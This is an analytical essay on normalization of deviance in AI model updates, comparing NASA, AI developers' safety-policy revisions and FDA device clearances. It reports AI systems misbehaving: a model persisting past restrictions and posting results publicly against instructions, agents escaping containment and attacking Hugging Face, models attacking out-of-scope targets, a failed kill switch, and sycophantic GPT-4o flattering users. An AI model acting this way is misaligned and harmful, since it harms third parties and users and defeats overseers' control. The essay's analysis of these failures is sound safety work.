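NASA had written design standards that ruled out both kinds of damage. AI developers have fewer established standards for judging a model. Barkett and colleagues argue that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline, and nobody recognizes a bad practice as a deviation. This strengthens the worry, but it also stretches Vaughan's term, because an organization cannot deviate from a standard it never had. Developers do set some limits for themselves. OpenAI, for example, has a policy for handling severe risks from its models, called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company designed the framework to be revised so that it would not get stuck with obsolete methods. That is sensible in a young field, but it also makes the standard easier to loosen.

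Engineers could remove a Shuttle O-ring and measure its erosion to a thousandth of an inch. Barkett and colleagues concede that faults in AI systems are more diffuse, and that people often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from normal behaviour. They think this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct faults they do not see. It does make undetected drift more likely, but it weakens the parallel with NASA, whose engineers saw the damage and explained it away. Reviewers who do not notice a fault need better detection before firmer standards will help.

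Unlike NASA, which could not repeat a launch under identical conditions, an AI developer can give a model the same prompt a thousand times. This advantage shrinks for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying past cases in which a model had taken unwanted actions, and cautions that the model might not try the same thing again, because of randomness and the company's inability to reconstruct the conditions perfectly.

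Each retrained version of a model is, to some degree, a new object. The 112 flights that NASA's tank project cited as free of serious foam damage at least involved the same kind of vehicle. A model's safety record comes partly from earlier models that may have behaved differently. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past successes as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation. This difference strengthens the worry about normalization of deviance, because past success is even weaker evidence of safety for AI models and because retraining gives the system more scope to change.

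On the other hand, new AI versions are often better than the ones they replace, whereas an O-ring did not improve from one flight to the next. That weakens the worry, since there is no reason to expect every measure to get steadily worse. But one change can improve some behaviours and harm others. OpenAI trained an internal model to work on hard problems for very long periods, and it helped to settle a mathematical conjecture. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. Its persistence made it both useful and harder to control. A reviewer who averages all the measures could record such a change simply as an improvement.

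AI developers' biggest advantage over NASA is that they can withdraw a bad version and restore an old one, while NASA could not call back a Shuttle after liftoff. But somebody still has to notice the problem, and restoring an old version cannot undo what the model has already done. In one of OpenAI's tests, the long-running model was supposed to report its results only on an internal channel, but it posted them on the public page of a contest for training small language models quickly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

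Slow drift makes rollback less useful. If the violation rate has climbed from 2 to 8 percent in 12 equal steps, restoring the previous version only lowers it to 7.5 percent. To get back to 2 percent, the developer would have to go back 12 versions and lose every improvement and security fix made since. Rollback also doesn't restore a standard that has shifted, because people's expectations don't change back when the old version returns.

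AI developers also know much more about this kind of failure than NASA did. Barkett and colleagues concede that the field has safety teams and has published widely on how organizations fail, but they argue that awareness is not enough if organizations keep the same structure. They admit that this claim is easier to make than to verify.

The loss of Columbia was not a fair test of whether knowing about normalization of deviance helps prevent it, though it seems to suggest that it doesn't. As Vaughan recounts, NASA responded to the Challenger accident by setting up databases to track anomalies over time, bringing engineers into every level of the readiness reviews and vowing to treat the Shuttle as experimental. But the Rogers Commission had not named NASA's culture as a cause of the accident, so NASA mostly tried to fix other things, and budget decisions by the White House and Congress later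 undermined some of its reforms. Knowing the theory probably makes the same drift in AI updates a little less worrying, but nobody has shown by how much.

### The case for small, frequent releases

Some developers would say that small steps are the safer way to proceed, contrary to what the Shuttle comparison suggests. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, to arrive as a sudden jump. It thought the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, so it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. It calls releasing them step by step "iterative deployment", and argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

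Software engineers make a similar case for small releases. If a program fails after one change, the cause is fairly obvious and the change is easy to undo. If it fails after a release that combined 12 changes, engineers have to find out which change or combination of changes was responsible, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad. Users also find problems that no tester thought of, and a developer who releases rarely will discover them later, in a system that differs more from the last version anybody understood.

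The long-running model is good evidence for this. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group inside the company and monitored its behavior. The model did things that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

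OpenAI was judging its own work and gave no figures for the replay. It rated every action the safeguards missed as low in severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. The rating may be fair, since the damage might have stayed on one machine. But a reviewer should ask whether OpenAI based the rating on what could have happened or on what did, because NASA habitually judged foam strikes by the damage they had done so far.

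OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often, and says it is doing so without weakening the safeguards. The first version was deliberately conservative, so this could easily be ordinary learning. But *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports a concern, raised in several papers from other industries, that people may treat a new protective measure as the solution to a problem and then take more shortcuts. OpenAI could tell whether an adjustment is ordinary learning or a shortcut by running each adjusted monitor on the original replay cases as well as recent ones.

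Small releases help most with abrupt and fairly conspicuous failures like the ones in this episode, but they make slow drift harder to see. In the running example, detecting the whole rise from 2 to 8 percent would take about 160 prompts per version, but detecting any one of the 12 steps would take at least 10,900. The argument from software also depends on small changes having small effects. Retraining a model for one purpose can alter its answers to unrelated requests, so the cause of a failure may not be obvious even after a single change.

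None of this requires a developer to release less often. It can keep updates small, so that they are easy to roll back, and also compare each one with a fixed reference to see the total change. The harder disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Barkett and colleagues object to staged releases in which moving to the next stage is the default and stopping requires evidence of failure. They would require evidence of safety before each stage. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, similarly argued that the company's statement on safety subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI's plan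 relies on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should have to prove them.

In an older statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. But a reviewer who compares each release only with the previous one may never notice such a shift, because it can build up through small changes. The promise would be stronger if OpenAI wrote down in advance what level of harm, measured from a fixed point, would make it stop releasing models.

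### The problem of hindsight

Researchers usually identify normalization of deviance by starting with a disaster and working backwards. This makes the theory look more predictive than it may be. Since the Shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, investigators of almost any accident could have found one that NASA had come to accept. They had much less reason to write about accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, also warns that hindsight distorts how investigators see earlier decisions. Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing how the signals looked to NASA's engineers at the time, when they seemed mixed, weak or routine. Her method helps explain the engineers' decisions, but it cannot show how often similar ones end badly.

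Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. To measure that, researchers would need to study organizations that accepted similar deviations and had no accident.

Sedlar and colleagues' review only partly fills that gap. They searched four databases in 2021 and found 33 papers that applied the theory in high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare. The papers described broadly similar patterns across industries, but their emphasis differed somewhat. For example, 11 of the healthcare papers mentioned production pressure, but only three discussed people losing their sense of danger, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

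The review cannot show that the pattern causes accidents or how common it is. Twenty-one of the papers used secondary data, and seven others were case studies. One person coded the material, nobody scored the papers' quality, and Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested. They also excluded papers that did not refer to normalization of deviance or of risk, so they were bound to find it in every sector they examined. Barkett and colleagues nevertheless cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in all of those sectors.

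A few of the papers did look at everyday work. In one set of interviews, experienced pilots reported getting used to the risks of flying in bad weather. Another study found that train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. So researchers can find normalization without starting from a disaster. But according to a paper on the oil and gas industry cited in the review, shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. If that is typical, most normalized deviations break a rule without causing serious harm.

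The review also describes a count of anomalies in the Shuttle program, which found that reports declined before both accidents. The researchers who did the count thought NASA had probably stopped reporting familiar problems. But reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems, so the trend alone does not show why they declined. Sedlar carried out the review as part of a doctoral project at the University of Aberdeen. To validate the review's model, the project also included an analysis of real incidents, which again started from cases where something went wrong.

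The same objection applies to related theories to different degrees. Jens Rasmussen's migration model holds that people under pressure to save money and effort keep adapting how they work, and so tend to move towards the boundary of what is safe. The boundary stays fixed while practice moves, so the model is closer to a moving system than to NASA's moving standard. Because the model is about ordinary work, researchers can also test it in organizations that have had no accident. Scott Snook's idea of "practical drift" came from a single disaster in 1994, when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Local units had slowly replaced the written procedures with habits that suited their own work, and the habits clashed when the units had to rely on each other. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" describes organizations under long competitive pressure, where each small adaptation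 makes the next one easier to justify. Because the name includes the outcome, it is hard to say what drift without failure would look like.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for normalization in AI before a disaster by examining successive revisions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing, the revisions should follow events such as a competitor's release, and the wording should become more permissive. This would help, but it is only a partial test, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. New safety information can be a good reason to relax a rule that was too strict, and competitors release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release.

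The objection does not change how small steps add up. A model whose violation rate has risen from 2 to 8 percent has become worse, whether or not such changes usually end in disaster. AI developers could also supply the comparison that accident researchers lack, because a developer that has kept its old versions can run them all on the same tests and measure how far their behaviour moved, including in years when nothing went wrong. To learn whether the standard for approval also moved, researchers would need the limits and waivers in force when the developer approved each version.

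## What the public record shows about AI developers

AI developers publish their safety policies, date each revision and usually explain it, so outsiders can try the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, which is to check whether revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization. Barkett and colleagues also predict that clauses letting a company adjust to its competitors will become more entrenched if standards are slipping, and that companies will qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which they require more protection if they are learning.

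The word "qualify" is open to dispute, because a new qualification can make a threshold more accurate or just harder to reach. The test also does not cover a company that never had a standard for the behaviour in question, or one that kept its practices the same while its models became more dangerous.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place or pause once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every revision, usually with a reason.

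| Version | Main change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full assessments instead of three; a case that the model is far from each threshold, instead of tests fixed in advance | The short interval favoured frequent tests over good ones; fixed tests may miss new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
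| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main route to the harms in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause pledge; new Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | Competitors might not pause; thresholds are ambiguous; one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust may request outside review of Risk Reports | None in the changelog |
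| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | The threshold had proved hard to define |

Judged by its stated reasons, version 2.0 looks like learning. But Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company then doubled the interval. It may well have learned that the deadline was too short. The longer interval also means that the same delay would no longer be a breach.

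Version 2.2 came out in the month Anthropic first put its stricter safeguards into effect, a date Anthropic (2026) gives in its announcement of version 3.0. Until then, the security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic justified the change with an argument about how the harm would happen and did not cite a new finding.

One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic replaced it with a single threshold it had previously used for a higher level, a model able to compress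 two years of AI progress into one. A model close to the old threshold was therefore further from the new one, although the model itself had not changed.

In all three cases Anthropic loosened a requirement at about the time it began to constrain the company. NASA did the same with its limits on O-ring erosion. But the timing alone doesn't show normalization, since a company is likely to examine a rule most closely when it first has to apply the rule. A reviewer can learn more by asking what kind of evidence prompted the change. New evidence that the danger is smaller than expected supports the view that the company was learning rather than normalizing deviance. Evidence that the rule is difficult or expensive to follow is much weaker support, because the rule would be just as difficult or expensive to follow if the danger had grown.

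### The pause pledge

Most of the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge concern the difficulty of keeping it. The company wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it could not tell from its tests whether they had passed them. It also said that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the highest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

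This revision counts as normalization under Barkett and colleagues' test because Anthropic itself named competition as a cause. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is right, a competitor's behaviour is relevant to safety, and the test cannot classify the revision. However, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and it loosened the pledge because of a forecast about its competitors.

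The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that on the day of the revision, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its restrictions on military use of its models. There is no evidence that the ultimatum affected the pause pledge, which belongs to a different policy, but a researcher who matched revisions to nearby events could easily link the two.

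The history of one clause fits the prediction about competitors better than the dates do. In version 1.0, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and would lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Since version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors have stronger ones or if it has a clear lead.

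Williams and Freund were less worried than some critics about the loss of the pledge, partly because its escape clause had always made it conditional. That is a fair point when the new policy is compared with version 2.2, but a much weaker one when it is compared with version 1.0, whose escape clause required an emergency. Policies can drift in the same way as models, and a reader who compares each version only with the previous one will underestimate the total change.

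Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund ended up with a more positive view than they started with. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to keep it on paper, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the company was right to be open about this, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on.

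In Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance, an organization's standard moves without its members noticing. Anthropic's change differs in that the company replaced its limit deliberately and in public, which is known as re-baselining. Readers can still consult the 2023 text.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research again on 8 July 2026. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other obstacles slow it down so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic made the change because the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The change is reasonable given that purpose, and it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

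METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold in its policy. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

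Anthropic's decision to declare a threshold met early, based on a forecast, is evidence of learning, because a company stretching its limits to avoid them would be unlikely to do that. But the assessment may also have been franker because the policy was weaker, which would fit an argument Anthropic made for version 3.0. According to Williams and Freund, the company thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds met, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. By November, a declaration had much milder consequences. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

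Anthropic has also called for laws that would bind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. His proposal follows from the company's argument that one developer cannot safely slow down alone. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model. The proposal could therefore reflect concern about safety, commercial interest or both.

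The roadmap of safety goals gives a simpler example of a fixed reference. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces the original wording and reports that the company met the goal in October. Anthropic assessed its own success, but because it kept the original wording, anyone can check that it did not lower the target.

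### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it described as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and giving clearer guidance on how to reduce them. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment. So both companies had a clause about competitors by spring 2025, as the normalization account predicts. OpenAI's conditions make its clause harder to abuse, and the required announcement would at least stop the standard from changing unnoticed.

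According to Axios, OpenAI was planning in August 2026 to rewrite its safety rules after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing is consistent with OpenAI learning from the incident. To judge the content, a reviewer would have to compare the new rules with the 2023 and 2025 versions, because rules written after an accident can be stricter about that kind of accident and looser about others.

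### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an ordinary update is OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-4o, then the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the update passed review.

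OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each one, it typically tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

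The combined model's scores on standard tests, including tests of behaviour, then generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

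OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few people's misgivings were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

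The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI noticed an abrupt change within days and fixed it by going back one version, so this case does not show slow drift across versions. Neither account compares the model with the original GPT-4o of May 2024, so it is unclear whether the five earlier updates also made it somewhat more sycophantic. But small changes did add up within a single update, because staff had approved each of them separately.

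The OpenAI sycophancy case fits a gap in testing better than it fits normalization. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but nobody had turned that part into a test that could stop a release. The decision to release has more in common with Challenger, since doubts that people could not quantify had to outweigh reassuring figures, although the engineers at Thiokol could name the part they were afraid of.

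OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. Previously it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI made its standard stricter after a failure, so on paper it clearly learned from that failure. Its accounts were written too soon afterward to show whether the change worked, which depends on how often a qualitative objection has since stopped a release.

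In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that it had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This suggests a different explanation, because a degree of flattery that did little harm in 2024 could do more in 2025, even from an identical model.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded the limits set for them. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

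An incident alone is not evidence of normalization, because models had become much more capable and old containment measures might have failed even if everyone had applied them as strictly as before. How a company explains the incident is more informative. NASA began to overlook the danger of foam strikes when it classified them as a repair issue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, described its own incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. This explanation presents the incidents as a familiar engineering problem, but a model that attacks strangers when a faulty test setup allows it to is a new problem. Anthropic later walked the letter back, whereas NASA never did so with its description of the foam before the Columbia accident.

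David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI mostly fixed safety problems after they had appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and that AI companies need the same layers of redundancy as those industries.

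Barkett and colleagues suggest treating such testimony as data, and say that several people who left earlier described standards eroding as releases went by without visible harm. Robinson's complaint is somewhat different, because if OpenAI never had the safety practices of an airline, it cannot have drifted away from them. A reactive company also repairs a failure, whereas a company that normalizes deviance decides it can live with the failure. Robinson's account mainly supports the view that practices stayed the same while the danger grew, and he says the need for such practices is new because the systems have become far more dangerous in six months.

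Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, agreed with Robinson's central criticism and wrote that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement matters because people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a "massive success" because it was how people had learned about the dangers at all. Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, regretted having helped to popularize the idea. He objected to companies releasing models with flaws they already know about when they learn nothing by doing so and only release sooner, though he did not object to learning from experience. His criticism is the closest of these to normalization of deviance because it concerns known faults that people have decided to accept.

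### Ratings, pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own initiative, as "very low", and that of the next version, Opus 5.5, as "low". A company that had stopped noticing the danger would probably have repeated the old rating, so the change counts slightly against normalization. It could mean that the model was riskier, that the tests had improved or that the raters had become more cautious. But a reviewer should still ask which rating would stop a release. If Anthropic has not decided this in advance, it could approve a model rated "moderate" next time because that rating, like this one, would be only one step worse than the last.

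Some of the evidence behind such ratings also comes from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments against severe hidden misalignment, one of which is based on the company's experience with previous models. The other three rest on experiments with deliberately bad training, the current models' training, and direct tests of those models. That is better than relying only on a clean record, but a reviewer could reasonably ask whether the conclusion would hold without the argument from previous models.

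OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that overseers would find it harder to detect misbehaviour by watching the model work. It released the model anyway. Disclosing the decline is a good sign, and other safeguards may have made up for it. The release would be a case of normalization of deviance if OpenAI had once set a minimum for monitorability and then got used to falling short of it. If it never set one, further declines will not breach any standard.

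OpenAI has also paused work when it could have continued. In August 2026, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported a broader training pause in September, after more incidents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A company that saw this behaviour as normal would have released the model, so the decision is the strongest evidence against normalization in the 2026 record. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI handles problems that attract little attention, because the company was acting after highly public failures and under political scrutiny. NASA also grounded its shuttle fleet over cracks and faulty wiring, yet it kept flying with foam loss.

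The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had run GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Previous-version review works well for a jump of this size. By the formula used for the 12 updates, a little over 30 runs of each model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the same rise had come in 12 equal steps, an 80 percent chance of detecting the first one would have required about 2,300 runs per version.

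## Choosing the reference version: medical devices and aircraft

When a change is smaller than the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, what a reviewer finds depends heavily on the reference version. The reviewer can compare an update with the previous version, the last version that had a full review, the original version or the best version so far. A fifth option is to ignore earlier versions and apply an absolute limit. (A full review makes the whole safety case again, without relying on the approval of any earlier version.)

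### Five references and one sequence

Suppose a developer releases eight versions of a model, with violation rates of 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 percent. The tolerance is 0.5 percentage points and the absolute limit is 3 percent. Versions 1 and 4 had a full review. Assume the reviewer knows the true rates, so there is no sampling error.

| Reference | Highest rate the reviewer accepts | First version rejected |
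|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 0.5 points above the version before | None |
| Last full review | 2.5%, then 2.1% after version 4 | Version 6 (2.4%) |
| Original version | 2.5% | Version 7 (2.8%) |
| Best version so far | 1.7% once version 3 is out | Version 5 (2.0%) |
| Absolute limit | 3.0% | Version 8 (3.2%) |

Previous-version review accepts all eight, because no version is more than 0.4 points worse than the one before. It is still worth doing. If the developer had followed version 3 with a candidate at 2.3 percent, the candidate would have passed against the original version, the last full review and the absolute limit, but failed against version 3. This comparison also takes the least work, because the previous version is still running and usually does the same tasks.

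When the reference is the last fully reviewed version, the result depends on when that review took place. If it had covered version 6 instead of version 4, the reviewer would have accepted rates up to 2.9 percent and rejected nothing until version 8. The advantage of this reference is that somebody has examined it thoroughly. However, the developer has to pay for the full reviews and keep an old version working between them.

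Comparing each new version with the original keeps total drift within one tolerance, but it allows later versions to lose improvements made since the original. The comparison also becomes less useful as models are used for new tasks. For example, if the original chatbot could not browse the web, it has no meaningful score on a test of safe browsing.

The best version so far is the strictest reference here. Using it means rejecting version 5, even though that version is no worse than the original, which could be a mistake if version 5 fixed a serious security flaw. When versions are judged on several measures, there may be no single best version, so the BAC policy described earlier compares a candidate with every approved model.

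The best measured score also partly reflects luck. If eight identical versions with a true rate of 2.0 percent were each tested on 1,000 fresh prompts, the lowest result would average about 1.4 percent. A ninth identical version would then exceed that result by more than a 0.5-point tolerance more often than not. A reviewer should retest the version with the best score on new prompts before using it as a reference.

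An absolute limit does not depend on any earlier version, so a run of approvals cannot move it. But in this sequence the rate more than doubles, from 1.2 to 2.8 percent, before the limit has any effect. Somebody also has to justify setting the limit at 3 percent, which is hard when nobody knows how much harm a given rate causes.

A reviewer can combine these references. The AEGIS system that Afdideh and colleagues built for medical AI uses all five except the best version so far. A reasonable minimum is to check every update against the previous version, the last fully reviewed version and an absolute limit. These checks would have stopped this sequence at version 6. The reviewer can then occasionally compare the current version with the original to check the total change.

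### The ancestry of a hip implant

US medical device regulation has used earlier products as references since 1976. Under a process called 510(k), a maker can sell a new device once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, as part of a chain that can run back to devices sold before the 1976 law. Clearance means that the FDA considers the new device no less safe and effective than its predicate, which may offer little assurance if nobody ever tested the predicate.

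Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one such chain. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip replacement in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, the Australian joint registry reported that an unusually high share of these hips needed repeat surgery. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent needed it within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

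The implant's predicates, traced back through their own predicates, included 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy's application compared each of three features with different predicates: a porous surface that bone could grow into, a metal ball moving against a metal cup, and an unusually large ball. No predicate had all three. Some of the predicates for the large ball were partial hip replacements, in which the metal moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup.

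An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's coding with one earlier version's and its refusals with another's. Each comparison might look fine even though nobody had examined a model that combined that coding with those refusals. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring one reference version for all the measures, or at least one that covers the combination.

The chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips used before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using them because they needed repeat surgery much more often than other hips. Comparing a new hip with these originals would therefore have been no better than comparing it with the latest predicate. A limit based on how other hips performed would have worked better. Between nine months and a year after surgery, patients with the ASR hip were already having repeat operations at about 2.6 times the rate of patients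 with other conventional total hip replacements. Ardaugh and colleagues suggest that a clinical trial might have found this before the implant reached the market.

The length of the chain is weaker evidence than it seems, because long ancestries are evidently common and Ardaugh and colleagues started from an implant that had already failed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors, and one had 165. The chain's contents, including mismatched parts and discontinued ancestors, are stronger evidence.

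NASA's reviewers might have recognized another part of the hip's history, a temporary exception that lasted for decades. Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical data, but the 1976 law temporarily let some of them use 510(k). In December 2012, Ardaugh and colleagues counted 19 types of high-risk device that could still use it. The FDA did not close this route to metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

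### Predicates for AI devices

Researchers use the term "predicate creep" for the gradual drift of a chain of devices away from its starting point. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* looked for it in the chain of earlier devices leading to the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. The FDA gives devices with the same intended use and technology a shared product code, so a new code partway along a chain marks a point where a device may have been compared with one that has a different intended use or technology.

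AI devices show how far a product's purpose can change. *Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint by Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), traced the lineage of 98 AI products that help radiologists find or diagnose disease. It found no mismatches in purpose among the 73 that only sorted urgent cases or flagged possible abnormalities. The other 25, which helped with diagnosis, all descended from two products.

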